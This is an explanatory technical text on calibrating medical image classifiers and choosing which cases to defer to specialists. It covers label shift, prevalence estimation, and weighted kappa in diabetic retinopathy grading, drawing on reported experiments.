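Constants fitted for class-bias correction can become wrong when disease prevalence changes. During an outbreak, a larger share of patients have the disease, but it looks the same on a scan as before. This kind of change, in the class shares but not in the images within each class, is called label shift. Label shift is a natural assumption when the disease causes what appears in the image, although a new scanner would violate it.

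If the clinic knows the old and new prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The clinic multiplies each class probability by the new prevalence over the old one, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new p_k = p_k × (new share of k / old share of k) / total over all classes

Multiplying a probability by a factor before renormalising is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to the logit. So the correction adds

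ln(new share of k / old share of k)

to the logit of class k, which makes it a class-bias correction whose constants come from prevalence and not from fitting to labels.

Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. The factor is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for disease and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for healthy. The odds of disease are multiplied by 3/0.78, or about 3.86, and the logit difference rises by 1.35 on every scan:

| Scan | Probability of disease at 10% | Prediction and confidence | Probability of disease at 30% | Prediction and confidence |
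|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | healthy, 0.95 | 0.17 | healthy, 0.83 |
| B | 0.20 | healthy, 0.80 | 0.49 | healthy, 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | healthy, 0.60 | 0.72 | disease, 0.72 |
| D | 0.70 | disease, 0.70 | 0.90 | disease, 0.90 |

At the old prevalence, a clinic would defer scan C first, then D, B and A. At the new prevalence, it should defer B first, then C, A and D, and C's diagnosis changes. A clinic that did not adjust the probabilities would give appointments to the wrong patients.

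Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 medical image tasks with two to eight classes. They trained a network for each task and tested it on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. In general, calibration error grew with the change in prevalence, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. They then fitted a temperature and class constants together, weighting each held-out image by the ratio of its class's new prevalence to its old prevalence. With this method, calibration error stayed close to zero over the whole range. On the two-class tasks, the error rate was on average a quarter lower than without recalibration.

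The method needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels, and slightly wrong estimates did little harm. Decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not generalize to the new prevalence. Godau and colleagues tested calibration and predictions but not deferral. By Chow's argument, better probabilities should also improve deferral, at least when the aim is a low error rate.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

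Often nobody knows the new prevalence. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a method in 2002 that estimates it from the classifier's outputs on the new, unlabelled scans:

1. Start by assuming that the new prevalence equals the old one.
2. Reweight every scan's original probabilities by the estimated new prevalence over the old one, and renormalise.
3. Average the reweighted probabilities over all the new scans. This average is the next estimate of prevalence.
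4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a sign is visible on 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, and the classifier's output depends only on that sign. At a prevalence of 10%, the correct probability of disease is 0.5 with the sign and 0.012 without it. Prevalence then rises to 30%, so the sign appears on 34% of scans. The first estimate of the new prevalence is the average predicted probability, 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.012, or 17.8%. Reweighting the predictions with that estimate and averaging them again gives 24.0%, and the next rounds give 27.4%, 28.9% and 29.6%. The estimates approach the true prevalence of 30%.

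Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood the 2002 method maximizes is concave, so the method cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. But its estimates depend on the quality of the classifier's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven new class shares, the median squared error of the estimated ratios (new share over old) was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. Methods based on the classifier's confusion matrix did better than the 2002 method when the probabilities were uncalibrated, but generally did worse once calibration included a fitted constant for each class.

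Alexandari and colleagues define the old prevalence as the classifier's average prediction rather than the share of each label in the held-out data. If the two differ, using the label shares makes the method find a shift even when there is none. In a retinopathy test with temperature scaling, using the label shares cut accuracy by 65 percentage points, while using average predictions raised it by about 3. Fitting class constants makes the two quantities equal, so both choices then gave the same gain of 4.6 points.

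More recent evidence on text suggests that the correction helps only modestly when no labels are available. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, applied the 2002 method to a commercial model that had not been trained on their tasks, using its average prediction as the old prevalence. Under simulated label shift, the ECE fell by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where it had been worst, with no significant change on the other three. Recalibration on labelled examples from before the shift lowered the ECE much further. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that a class with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero however much its prevalence rises. Their model gave the true class a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

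### A case where calibration made deferral worse

Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, tested how Platt scaling affects deferral. They trained ten networks to predict from DNA sequences whether each region was active in a given cell type. About a third of the regions were active. For each network, they split the held-out data in half in three different ways, which gave 30 runs. In each run, they fitted the calibration on one half and tested deferral on the other.

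They deferred 30% of cases and measured sensitivity (the share of active regions the network finds) at a specificity of 80%, meaning that the network correctly rejects 80% of inactive regions. The dropout score was the variance over 100 passes.

| How cases were chosen | Leukemia stem cells | Pre-leukemic stem cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0.651 | 0.688 |
| Closest to 0.5, uncalibrated | 0.737 | 0.751 |
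| Closest to 0.5, calibrated | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| Dropout variance, uncalibrated | 0.701 | 0.677 |
| Dropout variance, calibrated | 0.677 | 0.682 |
| Closest to the class shares, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.829 |
| Largest estimated gain in sensitivity, calibrated | 0.800 | 0.837 |

Deferring the cases closest to 0.5 is the same as deferring those with the lowest maximum class probability. In leukemia stem cells, calibration worsened this rule by 0.027 and deferral by dropout variance by 0.024. The whole difference comes from which cases were deferred. Platt scaling keeps regions in the same order by probability of activity, and the cut-off is reset afterwards, so changes in the predicted classes cannot explain it.

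The effect is not general. In the second cell type, calibration changed the first rule's result by only 0.002. It slightly improved deferral by dropout variance, which was still no better than not deferring. Across all their experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues found that calibration tended to help.

They attribute the weakness of the 0.5 rule to unequal classes, which make 0.5 a poor centre. With no information about a case, a calibrated classifier should output the class share, which is about 0.33 here and would be 0.5 only if the classes were equally common. Uncalibrated networks may have done better by accident, because their output of 0.5 did not correspond to a true probability of 0.5. The results of these networks also varied about three times as much between runs, which is consistent with the centre shifting from run to run.

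But a centre of 0.5 is poor only for some purposes. Suppose a calibrated classifier sorts 300 scans into four groups:

| Probability of disease | Diseased scans | Healthy scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 18 | 42 |
| 0.09 | 12 | 118 |

A third of the 300 scans are diseased. At a specificity of 80%, the clinic can accept 40 false alarms, so it flags the top two groups and reaches a sensitivity of 70%. If it can defer 60 scans, deferring the group at 0.50 and resetting the cut-off to keep specificity at 80% raises sensitivity to 72%. At the same specificity, deferring the group at 0.30, which is closest to the share of diseased scans, raises sensitivity to 75%, because the clinic had been missing many of the diseased scans in that group. However, deferring the 0.50 group gives the lower ordinary error rate. If the clinic predicts the likelier class for each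 of the remaining 240 scans, it makes 40 errors after deferring the 0.50 group and 52 after deferring the 0.30 group.

The genomics result doesn't contradict Chow's argument. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity is not an average over cases, since the cut-off depends on which cases remain. Calibration may have improved the ranking of DNA regions by their chance of being misclassified, while making the ranking worse for the measure the researchers cared about.

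An intercept can improve the same kind of measure when prevalence changes. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of cats and dogs and tested it on twice as many cats as dogs, with dogs as the positive class. They measured sensitivity at 99% specificity after deferring 30% of the images. Adapting the calibrated probabilities with the 2002 method raised sensitivity from 0.413 to 0.523 for the 0.5 rule and from 0.375 to 0.452 for dropout variance. Gains were similar on film reviews, and results on a five-grade retinopathy test also improved under all three scores. In the cat and dog test, the ideal correction moves the centre from 0.5 to 0.67 on the old probability scale. A specificity of 99% needs a high cut-off, so this move probably brought the centre closer to the cases that determine the result.

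### Vector scaling with many classes

Vector scaling fits two parameters per class, or 2,000 on ImageNet. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) fitted them on 25,000 images, or 25 per class, and measured misclassification AUROC on another 25,000. The AUROC was lower than with no calibration for 10 of 26 networks, mostly vision transformers, including the Swin family. It was lower than after temperature scaling for 21 of the 26. The largest loss was on the transformer ViT-L/16, where AUROC fell from 85.9% to 84.3%.

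Overfitting is a likely cause, and there is direct evidence that it affects calibration. With ResNet-50, the ECE on test images got worse as fitting continued. The researchers then changed the loss to depend only on whether each prediction is correct, and added a penalty that keeps the multipliers close to 1. This stopped the overfitting and reduced the average ECE of the vision transformers from 4.3% to 2.0%.

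If overfitting also explained the loss of AUROC, the same remedy should have restored it. The remedy recovered only about a fifth of the loss on ViT-L/16 and none on the larger ViT-H/14. It fully restored AUROC on ViT-B/16, but that network had lost very little. Overfitting therefore explains at most part of the loss in the networks that lost most. Vector scaling may also have corrected some low-confidence errors, which can lower AUROC even as the classifier improves.

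The results look much better with fewer classes. Vector scaling raised AUROC or left it almost unchanged on nearly all the networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and text. The largest gains were on food reviews, with three classes and almost 79,000 calibration texts, where one language model's AUROC rose from 81.3% to 85.8%. Most medical classifiers have a similar number of classes, but few hospitals can set aside that many labelled images for calibration.

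## Grading diabetic retinopathy: the three scores compared when accuracy is not the goal

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Most screening photographs show healthy eyes, and some grading errors are much worse than others, so researchers often judge a grading network by weighted kappa instead of accuracy.

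Shrikumar and colleagues, who tested deferral on DNA sequences, also compared entropy, maximum class probability and dropout variance on diabetic retinopathy grading. The results below come from the version of their paper titled *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*. A later version, *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018), has the same numbers in its retinopathy tables.

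### The experiment

The photographs came from a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Shrikumar and colleagues used an existing network, which Jeffrey De Fauw had published after finishing fifth, and tested it on 3,514 labelled images that he had held out for evaluation.

They split these images into two halves, one for calibration and one for measuring kappa. Both eyes of a patient always went into the same half, and the two halves had roughly the same mix of grades. They repeated the split 30 times and averaged the results. They also flipped and rotated each image to make eight versions of it.

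Dropout variance came from 100 forward passes, as in the DNA test, while entropy and maximum class probability came from one pass with dropout off. Each score was tested with and without temperature scaling.

### How weighted kappa works

Weighted kappa compares the penalty for a network's errors with the penalty expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − actual penalty / chance penalty

In this competition, the penalty for an image was the squared distance between the true and predicted grades, so an error of four grades cost 16 times as much as an error of one. The chance penalty is what the network would incur on average if someone shuffled its predictions among the images. If N_i images have true grade i, the network predicts grade j for F_j images, and there are N images in all, then

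chance penalty = sum over all i and j of (i − j)² × N_i × F_j / N

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. With two classes, every error has a weight of 1.

For squared distances, the chance penalty per image can also be written as

variance of the true grades + variance of the predicted grades + (difference between their means)²

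Kappa therefore measures squared error relative to how widely the grades are spread. A clinic that defers images changes both.

### Results with the original mix of grades

Without deferral, the network's kappa was 0.810. The table shows kappa on the images that remained after deferring 10% or 30%:

| Score | 10% deferred, unscaled | 10% deferred, temperature-scaled | 30% deferred, unscaled | 30% deferred, temperature-scaled |
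|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.838 | 0.842 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.753 | 0.752 |
| Dropout variance | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.654 |

Deferring 10% of the images raised kappa slightly when they were selected by entropy or maximum class probability, but lowered it when they were selected by dropout variance. Deferring 30% left kappa lower than with no deferral for all three scores.

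Temperature scaling does not change the predicted grades here, so it can affect kappa only by changing which images the clinic defers. With 30% of images deferred, entropy and maximum class probability gave the same kappa before scaling, and entropy's was 0.015 higher after it. This would be consistent with a fitted temperature above 1, since raising the temperature makes the two scores rank images less similarly. Scaling made dropout variance perform worse at every deferral level Shrikumar and colleagues tried, from 10% to 30%.

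The test was also repeated with grades predicted from the average of 100 dropout passes. The base kappa was 0.811. With temperature scaling and 30% of predictions deferred, it fell to 0.741 for entropy, 0.735 for maximum class probability and 0.661 for dropout variance. Averaging the passes therefore did not stop deferral from lowering kappa.

### Why kappa can fall while accuracy rises

The following calculation is a derivation, not a result from the paper. Suppose a two-class classifier reads scans from 100 patients, and the clinic then defers 30 of them:

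| | True negatives | False positives | True positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| 70 patients kept | 66 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.957 | 0.379 |

Deferral removes seven of the ten errors, so accuracy improves, but it also removes 17 of the 20 patients with the disease. Among all 100 patients, shuffled predictions would produce 30.8 errors on average, so kappa is 1 − 10/30.8, or about 0.68. Among the 70 who remain, shuffled predictions would produce only 4.8 errors, so kappa is 1 − 3/4.8, or about 0.38. Kappa falls because deferral reduces the actual errors by 70% but the errors expected by chance by 84%.

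The lower kappa reflects how little the classifier now adds to what the clinic could have guessed. Calling all 70 remaining patients healthy would also give an accuracy of 0.957.

The same thing probably happened with the retinal photographs. If a network is most certain about healthy eyes, deferring uncertain images removes many of the diseased eyes, and the remaining grades vary little. The published tables report kappa but not accuracy or the mix of remaining grades, so they are not enough to confirm this.

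A lower kappa on the kept cases also doesn't mean patients are worse off. Suppose a specialist reads the 30 deferred scans and gets them all right. Across all 100 patients, the clinic then makes 3 errors instead of 10, and kappa rises from 0.675 to 0.904, even though deferral nearly halved kappa on the 70 scans the classifier kept.

When kappa is calculated over all patients, including those whose images are deferred, the spread of true grades is fixed and the spread of assigned grades usually changes little. Kappa then depends mainly on the total squared error. If the specialist grades perfectly, the best images to defer are therefore approximately those with the largest expected squared error, which is Chow's rule with squared distance as the loss. Shrikumar and colleagues measured kappa only on the kept images, which is right for judging the network on its own but not for judging the clinic.

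### Choosing cases by their effect on kappa

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed choosing cases by how much deferring each one is likely to improve the measure of interest. For kappa, the method works as follows:

1. Calibrate the network's probabilities.
2. Add up the probabilities over all images to estimate how many have each grade and how large the total penalty is.
3. For one image, calculate what kappa would be without it if its true grade were 0, then 1, and so on up to 4.
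4. Average these five values, weighted by the image's calibrated probabilities.
5. Repeat this for every image, and defer those whose removal gives the highest expected kappa.

The method needs no labels for the new images because it uses the calibrated probabilities instead. When the measure is accuracy, the method defers the images with the lowest maximum class probability.

The example with 100 patients shows how it can differ from the usual scores. Deferring a single patient changes kappa by these amounts:

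| Patient deferred | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| True negative | −0.001 |
| True positive | −0.015 |
| False positive | +0.026 |
| False negative | +0.026 |

Deferring a correct "disease" prediction lowers kappa about 19 times as much as deferring a correct "healthy" one, because diseased patients account for most of the spread in the labels. Suppose the classifier calls one patient healthy with a probability of 0.9 and another diseased with a probability of 0.7. Deferring the "healthy" prediction changes kappa by +0.002 on average, and deferring the "disease" prediction changes it by −0.002. A clinic aiming for a high kappa should therefore defer the "healthy" prediction, even though it is the more confident one. Using entropy or maximum class probability would defer the "disease" prediction instead.

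In this example, deferring a "healthy" prediction raises expected kappa whenever its probability is below 0.97, while the limit for a "disease" prediction is 0.64. Giorgio Fumera, Fabio Roli and Giorgio Giacinto proposed a separate threshold for each predicted class in 2000. Their method searches for the thresholds on labelled data, so the thresholds may become unsuitable when prevalence changes.

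On the retinal photographs, choosing cases by their estimated effect on kappa worked much better than any of the three scores. All results in this table use temperature scaling:

| Share deferred | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on kappa | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| Closeness to class prevalences | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Entropy | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.804 | 0.767 |
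| Maximum class probability | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.752 |
| Dropout variance | 0.785 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.654 |

With entropy, kappa peaked at around 15% deferred and then fell quickly. With the estimated effect, it was still rising at 30%.

The method has two practical limitations. It estimates the effect of deferring each image alone and then defers many together, even though each deferral changes the value of the next. It also needs a batch of images, because the effect of deferring one depends on the others. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that a clinic that receives scans one at a time use a representative batch to work out which kinds of output to defer.

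The same approach works for other measures. In their test on DNA from leukemia stem cells, they measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random active region gets a higher predicted probability of activity than a random inactive one. The area was 0.811 without deferral. With calibrated probabilities and 30% of cases deferred, it was 0.859 when they chose which cases to defer by the estimated effect on this area, 0.842 with maximum class probability and 0.822 with dropout variance.

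### Closeness to the class prevalences

The second-best method at 30% does not use the definition of kappa at all. Like the similar rule for DNA sequences, it defers the images whose predicted probabilities are closest to the overall share of each grade. Shrikumar and colleagues measure closeness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = entropy of the average of the two lists − average of their entropies

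It is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the prevalences, and the clinic defers the images with the lowest values first.

This rule can differ greatly from maximum class probability. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, report the mix of grades in EyePACS, the image collection behind the Kaggle competition. In its test set, grades 0 to 4 made up about 74%, 7%, 15%, 2% and 2% of the images. Suppose a network outputs exactly these probabilities for one image, and splits its probability evenly between grades 3 and 4 for another:

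| Output | Maximum class probability | Entropy (nats) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prevalences | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Half grade 3, half grade 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Ranking by maximum class probability would defer the image split between grades 3 and 4. That removes a severe case from the kept images, even though the prediction can be wrong by at most one grade if the probabilities are right. Ranking by entropy or by closeness to the prevalences would defer the other image. Entropy may have done better than maximum class probability at most levels of deferral because it tends to be high when the network is unsure among three or more grades, and the network must then give some probability to grades that are at least two apart.

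### When severe disease is more common

Shrikumar and colleagues also simulated label shift by evaluating on one copy of each grade 0 image, two of each grade 1 image, five of each grade 2 image and eight of each grade 3 or 4 image. They applied bias-corrected temperature scaling throughout and compared results with and without using the 2002 method to adapt the probabilities to the new prevalences.

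This table shows kappa after deferring 30% of the images, and the gain over no deferral:

| Method | Not adapted: kappa | Not adapted: gain | Adapted: kappa | Adapted: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0.732 | – | 0.782 | – |
| Entropy | 0.784 | 0.052 | 0.843 | 0.061 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.779 | 0.047 | 0.834 | 0.052 |
| Dropout variance | 0.753 | 0.021 | 0.791 | 0.010 |
| Estimated effect on kappa | 0.823 | 0.091 | 0.856 | 0.074 |
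| Closeness to class prevalences | 0.846 | 0.114 | 0.840 | 0.058 |

Adaptation raised kappa for entropy by 0.059, but 0.050 of that came from better predicted grades, before any deferral. The other 0.009 came from a larger gain through deferral. With 10% deferred, the gain for entropy was 0.028 without adaptation and 0.027 with it. With 30% deferred, adaptation reduced the gain for dropout variance. So adaptation mainly improved the network's grading and did little to make the three scores better for selecting which images to defer.

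Even this comparison of gains is imperfect, because adaptation changes some of the predicted grades and so gives the scores different errors to find.

This time, deferring 30% of the images by any of the three scores improved kappa, as the explanation based on spread predicts. If the held-out images had the same mix of grades as the EyePACS test set, the extra copies would reduce the share of healthy eyes from 74% to about 37% and raise the variance of the true grades from about 0.95 to 1.7. A clinic could then defer many diseased eyes and still keep a wide range of grades. The calibration method also differed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, because deferring by any of the three scores had lowered kappa in the original mix with or without temperature scaling.

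### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment used a single network from 2015, so it does not show how the scores would compare on a network with a different design or training method. De Fauw had already used the same 3,514 images to evaluate the network, and if those results influenced his design, the base kappa may be somewhat too high.

Each half contains about 1,757 photographs. Making eight copies of each gives about 14,000 images but adds no patients. At the EyePACS mix of grades, only about 80 photographs in each half would be grade 3 or 4, and these have a large influence on kappa. The simulated label shift depends even more heavily on the same few severe cases.

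Repeating the split 30 times does not solve this, because any two evaluation halves share about half their images. At 30% deferred, the standard errors for the three scores were between 0.006 and 0.010. These measure how much kappa varies with the split, not how much it would vary with new patients or a newly trained network. The significance tests treat the 30 overlapping splits as separate experiments, so they overstate the evidence.

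The large differences are still informative. When 30% of cases were deferred, choosing which to defer by their estimated effect on kappa beat entropy by 0.125, and entropy beat dropout variance by 0.113. Entropy's 0.015 advantage over maximum class probability is much less certain.

### Later tests with kappa

The closest later test is by Jaskari and colleagues, who trained ten types of network to assign the same five grades, using either EyePACS or images from routine care in Central Finland. The EyePACS test set had 42,669 images and the Finnish one 11,285. They deferred images by entropy and by a score of their own based on kappa, but did not test maximum class probability or dropout variance.

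Their score, QWK-Risk, starts from a table of true and predicted grades on validation images. It adds each new image to that table and calculates the expected kappa, using the network's probabilities for both the true grade and the predicted one. The images with the lowest expected kappa are deferred first. Unlike Shrikumar and colleagues' method, QWK-Risk does not estimate the mix of grades in the new images.

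These are the results for three of the networks, each tested on images from the source it was trained on:

| Images | Network | No deferral | Entropy, 30% deferred | Entropy, 50% deferred | QWK-Risk, 30% deferred | QWK-Risk, 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Single network, dropout off | 0.797 | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| EyePACS | MC dropout | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.906 | 0.920 |
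| EyePACS | Ensemble | 0.813 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| Finland | Single network, dropout off | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.879 | 0.894 |
| Finland | MC dropout | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Finland | Ensemble | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.895 |

Deferring the 30% of images with the highest entropy lowered kappa for nine of the ten networks on the Finnish images but raised it for nine of the ten on EyePACS, although the gain for MC dropout was negligible. The drop that Shrikumar and colleagues found can therefore occur with networks other than De Fauw's, but it does not always occur, even on images from the same collection.

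The mix of grades may explain part of the difference. Only 24 of the Finnish test images were grade 4, and the variance of the true grades was about 0.53, compared with 0.95 for EyePACS. With so few severe cases, deferring even a small number of them removes much of that variance.

Entropy was still useful for the Finnish images when Jaskari and colleagues trained networks to decide only whether a patient needed referral, and measured the area under the ROC curve. With MC dropout, the area rose from 0.969 to 0.981 after deferring the 30% of images with the highest entropy, and to 0.986 after deferring 50%.

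QWK-Risk raised kappa for every network on images from its own training source. On a set of images from India, however, it lowered kappa for all the networks trained on EyePACS, while entropy raised it. Designing a score to improve kappa therefore does not guarantee a better choice of cases when the images come from a different source.

### Distance between grades and other measures

Unlike accuracy, kappa penalises distant errors more than near ones and corrects for chance. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, tested the effect of distance without the correction for chance. They measured the error rate and the mean absolute error, the average number of grades by which a prediction is wrong. They left kappa out because it becomes awkward to use when deferral leaves few cases in some grades.

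One of their scores considers each boundary between neighbouring grades. If q_k is the probability that the true grade is above boundary k, the score is

q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) + … + q_(K−1)(1 − q_(K−1))

With five grades, an even split between grades 0 and 1 scores 0.25 because only one boundary is in doubt. An even split between grades 0 and 4 scores 1 because all four boundaries are in doubt, although its entropy is the same.

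Haas and Hüllermeier compared six scores on 23 tabular data sets, using ensembles of decision trees and assuming that an expert would handle every deferred case correctly. For each score, they computed total uncertainty, disagreement between ensemble members and average uncertainty within members. When they pooled the results for all three, the scores that account for distance were significantly better for mean absolute error, and no score was significantly better for the error rate. For total uncertainty alone, the closest match to the entropy of a single network, no difference was significant. Accounting for distance therefore seems to help when distance matters, but the evidence is modest and does not come from images.

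They also advise against training a network directly on a measure such as kappa if the clinic needs the network's probabilities for deferral. Suppose three neighbouring grades are equally likely. A network trained with log loss does best by giving each grade a probability of one third, but one trained to minimise absolute distance does best by giving the middle grade a probability of 1, which hides the uncertainty.

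Other researchers have proposed different measures for classes of unequal size. *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate* (Castro, da Silva and Silva, 2025) averages the error rates of the classes, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Chow's argument doesn't apply directly to this measure either, because the weight of one error depends on how many cases of that class the clinic keeps. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) plots precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (sensitivity) at each level of deferral. On medical data with unequal classes, Fischer and Wollstadt found these curves more informative than an accuracy curve.

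For retinopathy, the most important errors may be missed cases that threaten a patient's sight. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues this because a missed case can lead to irreversible harm, while a false alarm leads only to another examination. It proposes a score that divides the disagreement among 30 passes of a Bayesian network into a contribution from each grade. A clinic can then treat doubt about a severe grade differently from doubt about a mild one, which it cannot do using only dropout variance for the predicted class.

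## Benchmarks on medical images like those used in training

In the retinopathy experiment evaluated by weighted kappa, dropout variance did worst of the three signals. Two other studies from the same period used different measures on the same collection of photographs, and the results of both favoured dropout.

### The early case for dropout

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained one network to detect mild retinopathy or worse and another to detect moderate retinopathy or worse. Both had dropout after every convolutional layer, at a rate of 0.2. They ran each image through the network repeatedly with dropout left on. The average probability of disease was the prediction, and the standard deviation, which ranks images in the same order as the variance, was the uncertainty score.

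On the 53,576 Kaggle test photographs, deferring the 20% with the highest standard deviation raised accuracy for mild disease to at least 90%, compared with about 87% when a random 20% were deferred. Leibig and colleagues reported most of their other results as the area under the ROC curve for disease, which measures diagnostic performance, unlike misclassification AUROC.

| Network and task | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred | 30% deferred |
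|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own network, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Own network, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| JFnet, mild or worse | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| JFnet, moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

JFnet, a network published by a high-scoring entrant in the Kaggle competition, gained less from deferral. The reason is unclear, because JFnet also performed better before deferral and had dropout only near its output.

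The standard deviation was also more often high in cases that doctors would recognise as doubtful. Nearly 20% of images with a standard deviation above 0.2 came from patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the other images.

Leibig and colleagues also turned dropout off and ranked images by the entropy of the plain output, which with two classes gives the same order as maximum class probability. Deferring images this way improved disease AUC less than deferring them with dropout uncertainty. For mild disease, deferring up to about 30% of images was worse than deferring at random. They concluded that the plain probabilities were miscalibrated and that deferral needed Bayesian methods. But the entropy of the prediction averaged over dropout passes did about as well as the standard deviation across passes, so the benefit did not depend on measuring disagreement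 between passes.

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned the task into a public benchmark. They trained nine networks from different random starts to detect moderate disease or worse, again with a dropout rate of 0.2. Their dropout score was the entropy of the average output over 100 passes. The table shows accuracy on the images that remained, in percent:

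| Images kept | Plain output | Average of dropout passes | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| 70% | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| 50% | 86.1 | 91.3 | 84.8 |

The 5.2-point gap at 50% is large compared with the standard errors, which were below one point. Deferring half the images removed about 72% of the errors with the dropout average but only about 56% with the plain output, barely more than the 50% expected from deferring images at random.

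Filos and colleagues attribute the difference to epistemic uncertainty, which the plain output does not capture. Their experiment cannot establish this, because their score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure how the passes differed. Because there were only two classes, the experiment in effect compared maximum class probability after averaging with maximum class probability from one pass, and did not test dropout variance.

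Other early studies made no such comparison. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, describes a study of retinal scans in which false positives had higher standard deviations over dropout passes than true positives. This gives reason to expect deferral to work better than chance, but no reason to prefer dropout to the classifier's plain output.

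### Did the plain output get a fair test?

In both studies the two scores seem to have come from the same networks, which would rule out differences in training as an explanation for the advantage. Filos and colleagues state this directly, and Leibig and colleagues describe their plain score as the output with dropout turned off. The predictions also differed, because the dropout score was used with predictions averaged over several passes and the plain score with predictions from a single pass. In Filos and colleagues' test, however, the two sets of predictions had almost the same accuracy before deferral.

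Miscalibration is not a very convincing explanation for deferral that performs worse than random. With two classes and a single forward pass, changing the softmax temperature does not change how the images rank by uncertainty, so overconfidence alone cannot cause this result.

The choice of measure may explain part of Leibig and colleagues' result, since disease AUC can fall when deferral removes errors. Suppose a calibrated classifier sorts 500 images into three groups:

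| Probability of disease | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 360 |

Deferring the 80 images in the middle group lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.4%. But disease AUC falls from 0.925 to 0.917, while random deferral would leave it unchanged on average. The ten diseased eyes that the classifier labels healthy now make up a sixth of the remaining diseased eyes, up from a tenth. Maximum class probability can therefore be the best score for reducing the error rate and still do worse than random deferral on disease AUC.

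Dropout variance may have flagged some of these confident misses. In Leibig and colleagues' data, images given a low probability of disease in a single pass without dropout had widely varying standard deviations across repeated dropout passes, so the repeated passes showed uncertainty in some images that had seemed certain.

This cannot explain the results of Filos and colleagues, who also found an advantage in accuracy. But their training loss gave the rarer class more weight because only about a fifth of the images showed disease. A network trained this way behaves as if the classes were equally common. If its outputs are otherwise correct, a prediction of "disease" at 0.8 is wrong about 51% of the time and a prediction of "healthy" at 0.6 only about 14% of the time, yet maximum class probability rates the first as more certain.

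A class-bias correction would lower the disease logit by about 1.4 and correct that order, but Filos and colleagues report no calibrated version of either score. The weighting also affected the dropout average, so it does not explain the gap between the two scores, but it made both worse in a way that one fitted constant could have corrected.

### Nine scores with the same training

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2022, comparing nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. They trained each ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 network from five random starts with a dropout rate of 0.1, and left dropout on at test time only for the MC dropout scores. Some earlier benchmarks had taken their softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, so their comparisons mixed the effect of the score with the effect of training with dropout.

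The baseline was the probability of the predicted class from one pass. The other scores were:

- MC dropout, with 10 passes
- Doctor, in the variant that ranks predictions in the same order as the Gini score
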